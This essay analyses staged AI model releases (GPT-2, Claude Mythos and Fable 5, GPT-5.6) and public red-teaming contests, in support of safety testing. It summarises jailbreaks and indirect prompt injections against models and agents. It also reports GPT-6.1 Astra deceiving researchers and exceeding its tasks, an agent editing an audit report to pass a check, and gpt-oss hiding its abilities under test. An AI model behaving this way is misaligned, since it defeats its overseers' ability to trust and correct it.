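GPT-2 was a language model that continued any text a user gave it. OpenAI announced it in *Better language models and their implications* in February 2019 but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, including fake news articles, impersonation and phishing messages. The company called this an experiment and admitted that the decision might be wrong. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, so it hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give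 people time to discuss the consequences.

In February 2019 OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions of GPT-2. It settled on a staged release in May and published the other three over the following six months.

| 2019 | Version anyone could download | What else OpenAI shared |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Outputs from all four sizes; the two largest models, with partners only |
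| August | 774 million | A technical report and a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. It put the weights online at each stage, so it could withhold the next size but could not take back the ones already released. In the staged releases of 2026 described below, the developers kept the models on their own servers.

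Four research groups studied the full GPT-2 model before its public release. Cornell University studied whether people believe model-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon tested the model for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after fine-tuning.

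OpenAI's February announcement displayed samples from the full model that its staff had "hand-chosen". The company said that a good sample took a few tries, and that about half of the outputs were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit. If half of all attempts succeed, a person who makes five has a 97% chance of getting at least one good result (1 − 0.5^5). Hand-chosen samples would therefore look impressive even if the model failed half the time.

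In May OpenAI published about 250,000 outputs for each combination of model and sampling method, too many for anyone to have picked by hand, so outsiders could measure how the withheld model usually wrote. They could not try their own prompts, so they could not find faults that appeared only with prompts missing from the dataset.

Hand-picked outputs are still the right evidence for some questions about disinformation, because a propagandist would also throw away bad drafts. In one Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. OpenAI explained in August that a person had selected some of the samples to imitate a real disinformation campaign. The 72% figure therefore measures GPT-2 working with a human editor and is weak evidence of what the model would produce alone.

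OpenAI's partners at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, which showed that such misuse was feasible. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company said was not accurate enough to use alone. If a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 posts, and a detector misclassified 5% of the machine's posts and 5% of the posts by people, it would catch 95 of the machine's posts but also flag 495 by people. About five in six flagged posts would then be written by people. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more.

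OpenAI also learned that other groups could reproduce GPT-2. By August it had talked to more than five that had done so. None had published a full-size version, and some developers of similar models had also chosen staged releases. By November, however, others had released larger models.

None of these findings stopped the release. OpenAI had said in August that a partner's discovery, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plans. In November it reported that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far" and published the full model. One reason it gave was that the full model scored only slightly higher than the version already available on Cornell's ten-point credibility scale (6.91 against 6.72).

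That comparison is weaker than it looks. The 355-million-parameter version had scored 6.07, so most of the increase came with the version OpenAI released in August. The "boiling frog" problem applies here again, because comparing each release only with the one before it can hide the total increase.

OpenAI's conclusion about misuse also rests on limited evidence. It had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing this and no actual cases. It had no usage logs for downloaded copies, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Most importantly, OpenAI published the conclusion on the day it released the largest version, so the conclusion could only cover the smaller ones.

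Outsiders disagreed about whether the effort was worthwhile. In MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had also staged a release, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field needed examples of how to handle risky research and that somebody had to create them. By that standard, the GPT-2 release succeeded even if the model was harmless. A harmless model may be the best one to practise on, but releasing it in stages can't show whether staging works for a dangerous model.

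### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start because, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), no company had safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model that good at hacking. Anthropic also expected others to build similar models soon.

In early April about 50 organisations received access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Most were companies that build or maintain software that many others depend on. On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more. Alongside its partners, Anthropic used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects.

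The partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software within about a month. Cloudflare, which runs much of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Outsiders cannot check most of the 10,000 because publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers.

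These are faults in the partners' software, not in the model. They are strong evidence of what Mythos Preview could do, but much weaker evidence of how it might deceive a user, give bad advice or comply with a criminal's request.

Anthropic published a fuller account of its scan of open-source software. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Human reviewers, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (91%) were real, but rated only 1,094 (62%) high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical bugs to the software's maintainers and knew of 75 that had been fixed.

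Finding the bugs had become easier than reporting and fixing them. Before a report goes out, someone has to reproduce the bug, judge its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a description the maintainer can use. The maintainer, often a volunteer, must then design and publish a fix, which took two weeks on average for a serious bug. Maintainers were already dealing with large numbers of poor bug reports written by AI, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

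People fix vulnerabilities faster when they find them in their own code. Anthropic reported that its business customers had used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because most of them were repairing their own programs. Opus 4.7 was also generally available, so these customers were limited by how they organised the work, not by access to the best model.

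Anthropic's public dashboard shows the progress of open-source patching since then. It counts bugs of every severity, so its figures can't be compared with the 530 and 75. Its later figures (Anthropic, 2026) can be compared with those for 22 May, which Coopersmith (2026) shared with an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source vulnerabilities, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
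|---|---|---|
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported bugs that had been patched doubled, but the number of unpatched bugs tripled. Over these 23 weeks, the number of reported bugs grew by about 149 a week and the number of patched bugs by about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported no new bugs.

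The true position is probably somewhat better, because maintainers sometimes fix bugs without announcing it and Anthropic can miss those fixes. Many of the reports were also recent. However, a published patch protects users only once they install it. The figures for the two dates are also not perfectly comparable, because in November Anthropic stopped counting many reports that duplicated others, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

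Anthropic's reporting is a second bottleneck. By November, its models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities, of which at most a quarter had reached a security firm or a maintainer. The firms had confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers after this review. Another 3,225 went directly to maintainers without an independent check, so some may be false alarms.

A head start therefore helps defenders less than the number of discoveries suggests. Finding twice as many bugs would not have doubled the number fixed, because the maintainers had no time for the ones they already knew about. At 23 patches a week, another month of restricted access would have produced about 100 more patches in open-source software. Giving maintainers more money and staff might have achieved more than extending the restricted access.

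Outsiders can check a small part of this record. Anthropic publishes a ledger with a digital fingerprint of each finding and reveals the details later, so anyone can confirm that it did not change them. In June the security company VulnCheck noted that the ledger listed only 27 fixed vulnerabilities and had no new entries for almost three weeks, although Anthropic had spoken of 88 advisories. The rule that details stay secret until a disclosure period ends may explain part of the gap. By November the number of advisories and similar records had risen to 733.

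### From the preview to the public

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company had strong enough safeguards to release a model like Mythos Preview. On 9 June it released such a model in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Glasswing partners could use Claude Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly a model too disruptive for the public had become available to everyone.

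The difference was Fable 5's guardrails, a set of classifiers that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. When a classifier flags a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to be overcautious and expected them to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic on such models for 30 days, including that of business customers, to help detect attacks spread over many requests.

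Before Fable 5 launched, red-teamers mainly looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. A public bug bounty produced none in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first test, but Anthropic released the model anyway. Anthropic argued that nobody can rule out such jailbreaks completely, and that the realistic aim is to make them slow and expensive enough to detect in time.

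The preview's own contribution is less clear. Anthropic credits the new safeguards to several months of work and to doubling the staff assigned to them in the month before launch, not to anything a Glasswing partner found. The limited preview gave the company time, but not enough for the patches. Most of the serious open-source bugs that Anthropic had reported in May were probably still open when Fable 5 came out, so protection depended mainly on the classifiers.

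Anthropic kept the two-part arrangement for its next models. On 1 September, it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Limited access has thus become a lasting arrangement for the partners' version rather than a stage before general release.

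### The US restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became public, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, citing national security. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut off both models for everyone.

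The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous. When it tested other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. If the tests were fair, this is a good marginal-risk argument, because an attacker would have gained nothing by jailbreaking Fable 5. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the conclusion.

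In response to the finding, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier.

Anthropic's testers had mainly been looking for a universal jailbreak, and the Amazon researchers' technique was narrower. Over 1,000 hours of testing for a universal jailbreak could end in success and still leave a narrower one in place. Whether the narrower one mattered depended on its severity, which Anthropic and the government had never agreed on. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily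 someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it.

Anthropic also promised US agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so the agencies could run their own tests before a broad release. If officials had examined the Amazon technique before 9 June, they might have asked for the same classifier without a 19-day interruption.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

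GPT-5.6 was a family of three models, of which Sol was the strongest. OpenAI announced a limited preview on 26 June because the US government had asked for one. The company opposed making such a process permanent. It wrote that this would keep the best tools from ordinary users and from people who defend computer systems, but it accepted a short delay as the best way to reach a general release within weeks.

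OpenAI may have found the request hard to refuse, even though the executive order of June 2026 had set up only voluntary evaluations. Techopedia relays a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn against a public release without prior approval. The Next Web (2026) describes the preview as the first time a leading American model was launched to a list of users managed by the government.

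About 20 organisations took part. The Next Web reports that the government approved each of them by name, whereas OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government they were taking part. Officials cleared the general release after 12 days, and it took place on 9 July.

It is not established that anyone found a fault during those 13 days, or that OpenAI changed the model or its safeguards because of the preview. When the preview began, OpenAI said it would continue testing. It rated the three models "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risks both at the start, in the preview's documentation, and at the end, in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July.

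IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI spent about 700,000 GPU-hours on automated red-teaming of GPT-5.6 before general release, and that the model's safeguards against hacking block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Because the 700,000 hours are a total, it is unclear how much of this work OpenAI did during the preview. The four private organisations that red-teamed the model started on 3 June, over three weeks before the first preview partner had access. A fix made in July could have come from their work or OpenAI's own.

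Even a well-run preview of this size would have left rare faults undiscovered. If each of the 20 organisations had used the model 1,000 times a day, they would have used it 260,000 times in 13 days. If none of those uses had gone seriously wrong, the 3/n rule would have excluded only failure rates above about 1 in 87,000. At ten million uses a day after general release, a failure rate at that limit would mean about 115 serious failures daily. The real uncertainty would be larger, because 20 trusted organisations are a narrow sample of users.

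The preview produced no public test results for the model, but it may have served other purposes. It gave officials time to reach a decision and let some defenders start early, though two weeks is about as long as a maintainer needs to patch one serious bug.

### Models held back in late 2026

OpenAI's next dispute about a release began inside the company. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra, and expected the new model to be much better at working without human help. On 28 September it announced that it would not go ahead. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

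OpenAI's own tests are the only known basis for its decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. Jain linked these problems to the model's persistence. A model that keeps trying past obstacles finishes more tasks, but it may also be more likely to bypass deliberate restrictions. Early customers might have welcomed the persistence before they noticed this risk.

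NPR calls the decision a delay, while Gangwar, relying on *The Wall Street Journal*, writes that OpenAI cancelled the launch. In both accounts, OpenAI changed the release because of a finding, which can't be shown for either GPT-2 or the GPT-5.6 preview. The timing also made the decision easier. OpenAI had launched three other models that month, so its customers already had something new, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, which made it a good time to appear careful.

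In November Anthropic went further and paused all general releases of new frontier models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said it would last until the company's filters against misuse had improved. The stated reason is similar to the one for restricting Mythos Preview in April, but the pause covers models that have not yet been named. The announcement is only days old, so there are no results to judge.

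The two findings that most clearly changed a release in 2026 both came from outside the limited previews. OpenAI's staff found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had it, and the Amazon researchers found their jailbreak after Fable 5 was public. This is a reason to doubt that giving a model to a short list of trusted users is a good way to find faults, though it may still give defenders time. However, these are only two cases, and companies may fix faults during a preview without telling anyone.

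### The missing comparison

To measure what a staged release achieved, one would have to compare it with releasing the same model to everyone on the first day, and nobody can observe both. The comparison is hardest when nothing goes wrong, because people would expect that outcome whether staging had kept a dangerous model under control or the model was harmless and needed no staging.

Suppose somebody believed in February 2019 that GPT-2 had a 10% chance of causing serious, visible harm if OpenAI released it all at once. They also thought staging the release was equally likely to prevent that harm completely or to make no difference. Nine months then passed without visible harm. This rules out only the case in which the model was dangerous and staging was useless, which had a probability of 5%. The chance that the model was dangerous falls from 10% to about 5% (0.05 / 0.95), while the chance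 that staging works rises only from 50% to about 53% (0.50 / 0.95). A staged release without visible harm is therefore decent evidence that the model was less dangerous than feared, but almost no evidence that staging helped.

Project Glasswing had visible benefits, but here too it is hard to tell how much staging the release contributed. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities with the help of Mythos Preview, and it would probably have fixed far fewer without the model. But if Anthropic had released the model to everybody in April, Mozilla would still have had it, and so would attackers and thousands of defenders who were not on the list. The benefit of staging is the difference in outcomes between the staged release and a general one, which a count of fixed bugs does not measure.

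Comparing staged releases with ordinary ones does not settle whether staging reduces misuse, because developers stage the models that worry them most. People might misuse staged models more often because these models were more capable to begin with, or less often because careful developers also build better safeguards. Even comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5, which are the same model with different levels of access, would not isolate the effect of the safeguards, because the public uses one and vetted partners use the other.

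Developers could still produce better evidence by stating before each stage which findings would stop the next one, which OpenAI did only vaguely for GPT-2. They could also publish a dated list of the faults found in each stage, noting who found them and what changed as a result. Such a list would answer the question that remains open for GPT-5.6, though it would not show what an immediate release would have caused.

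When more organisations qualify for early access than a developer can admit, the developer could choose the first group by lottery. Anthropic admitted about 50 organisations in April and 150 in June. If it had chosen the first group at random, researchers could have compared how many serious flaws remained in the two groups' software at the start of June. Anthropic instead started with the organisations whose software mattered most, so the groups are too different for a fair comparison. Even a lottery would measure only how much early access helps defenders, not how much harm the delay prevents among the public, because an attack made possible by a general release can hit both groups at once.

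## Public testing events and contests

Public contests, unlike limited previews, invite many strangers to attack a model, often for money. They are useful for testing the argument for having many testers, because the organisers record how many people took part and what they produced.

| Contest | What people tested | Participants | What they produced | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, August 2023 | Eight hosted models | 2,244 | 17,469 conversations | Points for each success |
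| DEF CON, August 2024 | OLMo, an open-weight model, with a separate filter | 495 | 200 reports | $7,400 paid out of $10,000 |
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge, March–April 2025 | 22 models working as agents | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million attempts | $171,800 |
| OpenAI's challenge, August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model | Over 5,900 | More than 600 submissions | $500,000 |

Participant counts can be misleading because many people who sign up do little. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in which only 217 of 504 registered people were active. OpenAI's challenge attracted over 5,900 participants, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), but the ranking had only a little over 600 places. Some entries came from teams, so more than 600 people may have done real work, but probably far fewer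 than 5,900.

### What large crowds find

The 2023 event took place at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Leading AI companies supplied the models. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), a White House post, called the event the first public red-teaming event of its kind. It lasted two and a half days and covered 21 topics, from hacking to misinformation, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. KQED reported that players earned 20 points for getting a model to defame a celebrity, for example, and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group of people.

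The event's 2,244 participants held 17,469 conversations with eight models on 21 topics. Spread evenly, that would have been about 104 conversations per model on each topic, enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones. CyberScoop wrote that the event showed wide gaps in the models' safety systems.

The Agent Red Teaming Challenge of 2025 produced about a hundred times as many attempts. Gray Swan, a company that runs such contests, organised it with the UK's AI Security Institute. The models worked as agents in 44 simulated jobs, such as shopping or handling medical records. Participants tried to make them break the rules of the job, either by writing to the agent directly or by planting instructions in material it would read, such as a web page or an email. Security researchers call the second method indirect prompt injection.

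*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports more than 62,000 successful attacks, about 3.4% of attempts. Every model broke the rules in every kind of behaviour the contest targeted. On average, indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. Larger and more capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

Those rates measure what motivated attackers achieved with live feedback, so they don't show how often an agent would fail in normal use. But one successful attack may be enough to leak a patient's records.

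The researchers then replayed a selection of the successful attacks against 19 models. Most models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest, broke the rules for nearly all behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models were especially likely to work on others. As with the earlier research on Vicuna and Llama 2, developers can therefore learn about possible faults in their own models from faults found in others.

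Gray Swan has since made these contests a regular event. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes one in which 464 people held 271,588 chats with 13 models and their attacks succeeded 8,648 times. Reflection, which develops the Beam model, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026 in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It has also entered Beam in a new three-week public bounty, which it calls the largest AI red-teaming challenge to date. The 2025 contest remains the largest with published results. Regular rounds could show whether new models resist attack better than old ones if the organisers reuse some tasks.

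### What different people notice

Organisers also want testers who differ from the people who built the model. The 2023 event included 220 community college students, and some participants came from groups usually left out of the early stages of new technology, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*. Austin Carson, one of the organisers, told KQED that people from different backgrounds use language and think about problems differently. This matters because attacks on a chatbot are written in ordinary language.

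Participants at the 2024 DEF CON event tested OLMo, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes two who succeeded. A security engineer looked for ways past the filter meant to block harmful requests. A policy researcher read OLMo's documentation, noticed that legal advice seemed to be an approved use, and showed that the model's advice was sometimes wrong or invented. A team made up only of hackers would probably have missed this problem, because finding it involved no attack.

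Most of the 495 participants behaved like the security engineer, though. The vast majority of reports concerned the filter, and McGregor and colleagues think they could judge all 200 partly because the hackers' experience was so similar. Opening an event to the public does not by itself attract a varied group of testers. People who attend a hacking conference are self-selected, and they are no more likely than a company's own red team to include many Swahili speakers or worried parents.

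Although OLMo's weights were public, most of the reports the judges accepted came from people who sent it prompts through a web page. The event therefore tested OLMo largely as a hosted model with a guardrail. It provides much evidence about how to run a reporting scheme but little about what people can find only by having the weights.

OpenAI's 2025 challenge came closer to testing that. Anyone could download gpt-oss-20b, and participants could examine its inner workings. Infosecurity Magazine noted that the model would run on most computers with 16 GB of memory. One entry used the model's internal activity to help explain why it confused a user's text with its own reasoning about the rules. Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* adds that the same fault appeared in OpenAI's hosted o4-mini. Outsiders who had only the hosted model could have seen the failure,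 but they could not have examined the model's internal activity to find the cause.

Participants presented other faults, including leaks of confidential documents and signs that the model hid its abilities when it suspected a test. Durner took part in the event, so he knew the work well but was not a neutral judge of the event.

### The cost of sorting reports

A public contest can produce reports much faster than anyone can check them. At the 2024 event, the organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose. Participants had to provide enough evidence of the flaw and show that it was important and contradicted the documentation. A panel from the Allen Institute and its partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged the reports on the spot.

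McGregor and colleagues compare each report to a small scientific paper that needs peer review. The panel sent most reports back at the first check, usually because the participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure instead of a pattern. In several cases, the participant's argument did not match the data, which the panel could see because the software recorded every prompt and reply. These records also stopped participants from submitting only the failures.

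During the first day, the panel began paying $50 for a striking single example to keep people interested, and kept the $500 prizes for evidence of a systematic fault. Participants then produced so many single jailbreaks that the panel stopped paying for them that evening. According to McGregor and colleagues, the security engineer would have given up without the small prizes. He later won two $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work.

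McGregor and colleagues do not say how many of the 200 reports they accepted but, judging by the payments, at most 110 earned money. The engineer earned $2,350 in all, which leaves $350 for small prizes, or seven at $50 each. If everyone else won only $50 prizes, the remaining $5,050 would have paid for 101 reports. If any of them won larger prizes, the total would be lower.

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, asked the public for examples of agents pursuing goals that nobody had given them. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Palisade received 295 submissions and rewarded nine, or 3%, with $3,750 in total. In one winning case, an agent doing a financial audit loosened the definition of a suspicious transaction and edited the report so that it would pass a check. Palisade wanted only the most compelling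 cases, so the 3% does not measure how many submissions were valid.

Palisade reduced the work by requiring each participant to package the example so that others could run it. Software ran the example, and an AI model looked for misbehaviour in the record before people read it. The 2025 agent contest divided the work similarly, with automated judges giving a quick first decision and experts from the British and American government institutes available for appeals. This saves time, but appeals mostly correct cases where the software missed a success, because participants who received credit by mistake have no reason to complain.

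Duplicates are also hard to remove. In the later Gray Swan contest, the organisers deleted duplicate attacks only when they had exactly the same text and were used on the same model and task. If two people each changed one word in a shared attack, their versions would still count as two successes. The 8,648 successes may therefore represent far fewer different weaknesses.

OpenAI's challenge shows how much expert time it can take to judge a contest with a large prize. Each team could submit up to five faults, so 600 submissions could have contained as many as 3,000. *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025), which set out the rules, named seven judges from OpenAI and elsewhere and gave them 16 days. If one judge had spent an hour on each submission, every judge would have needed about 86 hours, or roughly two working weeks. A small open-weight developer could not easily recruit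 such judges.

### Anthropic's invited and public tests

Two Anthropic tests, in 2024 and 2025, come closest to a direct comparison between selected testers and the public. Anthropic was testing classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In both tests it offered rewards for a universal jailbreak, which had to get detailed answers to nearly all of a list of forbidden questions.

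Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) chose people for the invited test in *Constitutional Classifiers* based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. The public trial followed in February 2025.

| | Invited test | Public trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | 405 people chosen from 800 applicants | The public |
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Length | Two months | 3 to 10 February 2025 |
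| Effort | About 4,720 hours | Over 300,000 interactions |
| Forbidden questions | Ten | Eight |
| Largest reward | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| General bypass | None | Found after the system had held for five days |

The figures for the invited test come from Sharma and colleagues, except for its length, which comes from Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers*. The hours spent on the invited test are an estimate based on usage logs and participants' own reports, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. A copy of that page gives the numbers for the public trial, and *Anthropic develops robust defense against universal jailbreaks* gives its top reward. If each interaction in the public trial took between 30 seconds and a minute, participants spent 2,500 to 5,000 hours on it. The total effort was therefore probably similar in the two tests, but the public trial took only about a week.

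The invited testers did find weaknesses. Of their 113 reports, nine answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of a model without safeguards. When Sharma and colleagues required about the same detail as that model, no report answered more than five. They also excluded 28 reports that did not apply. Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour of work, although nobody earned the full reward.

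Many of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the scoring more than in the model. Some participants got long, technical answers that scored points even when much of the detail was irrelevant. One apparent universal jailbreak was caused by an error in how Anthropic had connected the classifier, which let the system keep sending a short stretch of text after the classifier had flagged it. At DEF CON in 2024, the judges likewise discovered that the organisers had connected OLMo's filter more permissively than expected. Outsiders are useful for finding such faults because they test the whole system, while a company may test each part separately.

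The selected experts and the public seem to have faced different defences, which may explain why only the public succeeded. The prototype in the invited test refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, too much for a usable product. Anthropic then built a more practical version that increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and The Decoder's account suggests that the public attacked this version.

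If a tester disguised a harmful question so well that the classifiers treated it like ordinary traffic, the prototype would still refuse it 44% of the time. Ten such questions would all get through on the first try only 0.3% of the time (0.56^10). With the newer version, eight questions would all get through about 97% of the time (0.9962^8). Real testers could reword a refused question and try again, which would narrow the gap, but the prototype was clearly much harder to beat.

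Even without this difference, one success in the public trial would be weak evidence that the public is better at finding bypasses. If every active tester in either group had the same 1-in-339 chance of finding one, the public trial would produce one on average, and the smaller invited group would still have a 58% chance of finding none ((338/339)^183).

The public also had the advantages of fewer questions to answer, a larger top reward, and access to Anthropic's account of what the invited testers had tried. The invited testers had other advantages, including a description of the system's design. For most of the test, they also learned which of their answers had passed and could then try once more.

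Both groups attacked a hosted model, so the result had nothing to do with open weights. The tests compare two ways of choosing testers, and they provide little evidence about a published model, which people could run without the classifiers.

The invited test gave good evidence only about a version that Anthropic could not sell. Anthropic could have tested whether the public does better than selected testers by giving both groups the same version, questions, time and rewards.

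### Who decides what counts

Organisers choose which faults a contest targets, which limits what the crowd can find. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, welcomed the gpt-oss challenge but criticised its focus on new kinds of fault, such as deception and hidden goals. The challenge put less emphasis on familiar harms, including sexual abuse material, misinformation and unhealthy emotional attachment to chatbots. Under the published rules, a known fault scored zero for novelty, regardless of how many people it might hurt.

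The same rules barred participants from changing the model's weights, which a real attacker would probably do first. OpenAI had run its own fine-tuning tests before release, and it had obvious reasons not to pay strangers to build harmful versions.

Narrow rules can also hide partial failures. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic's invited test counted only a universal jailbreak as success, since a method that worked on some of the questions would also reveal a gap. Anthropic did pay for partial results and publish them, which partly answers his complaint, but its headline result covered only universal jailbreaks. The Amazon researchers' discovery in Fable 5 later showed that a narrower jailbreak can be serious enough to affect a release.

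The wording of testers' instructions may also matter. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied widely. Some simply asked people to make the model behave badly, while others named a single danger and defined it at length.

Feffer and colleagues then rewrote five sets of instructions from real exercises to create 45 versions, and gave each one to the same AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models. Instructions that named either a broad area or one exact harm led to more successes than instructions of intermediate specificity. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples of harm and lower when they included definitions of it. People may respond differently from software, so the exact pattern may not hold in a public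 contest. The experiment is still a good reason for organisers to publish their instructions along with their results.

Public testing events need some limits. The 2024 DEF CON event gave participants little direction, and the judges spent much of their time explaining what a good report looked like. Palisade instead set eight criteria, including "viral potential". That criterion suits a contest meant to raise public awareness, but a dull fault in a payroll program could do more damage than a shocking conversation. Organisers can reduce the problem by running a narrow contest for a specific danger and keeping a separate channel open for everything else.

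### What changed afterwards

The clearest documented change came from the 2024 event, where the panel updated OLMo's documentation while people were still testing. After the policy researcher's report, the panel added that OLMo was not meant for legal advice. This may help a careful company that reads the documentation before building a product, but it did not stop the model from giving legal advice. McGregor and colleagues expected the jailbreak reports to help only with the next versions of OLMo and its filter.

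CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, by the winner of the prize for the best single report, explains that participants were looking for major flaws that the model's documentation did not mention. A contest with that aim will naturally lead to better documentation, but whether the model improves depends on what the developer does afterward.

The gpt-oss challenge began on the day OpenAI published the weights, so its findings could not have changed the release. OpenAI promised in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) to publish a report on the challenge and a set of test data based on the confirmed faults, but neither seems to have appeared. OpenAI may have used the findings in later models, but there is still no public answer to Weedon's question of whether they would lead to "meaningful changes or merely documentation".

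The 2025 agent contest was better timed because several of its 22 models were unreleased, so their developers could have fixed faults before launch. The organisers also turned the successful attacks into a benchmark, keeping at most five for each model and task pair. They planned to keep the benchmark private so that developers could not train models to pass it and criminals could not copy the attacks. Gray Swan (2025) published the totals soon after the contest, but these do not show which faults each company repaired.

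Researchers at Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped run the 2023 event, said that public red-teaming does not replace other measures, according to *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024). They also noted that the event had covered only text. Their own report had co-authors from Cohere and Google, and companies and other partners saw it before publication. The report describes its analysis as independent, but readers would trust it more if firms that make such models had not helped write it.

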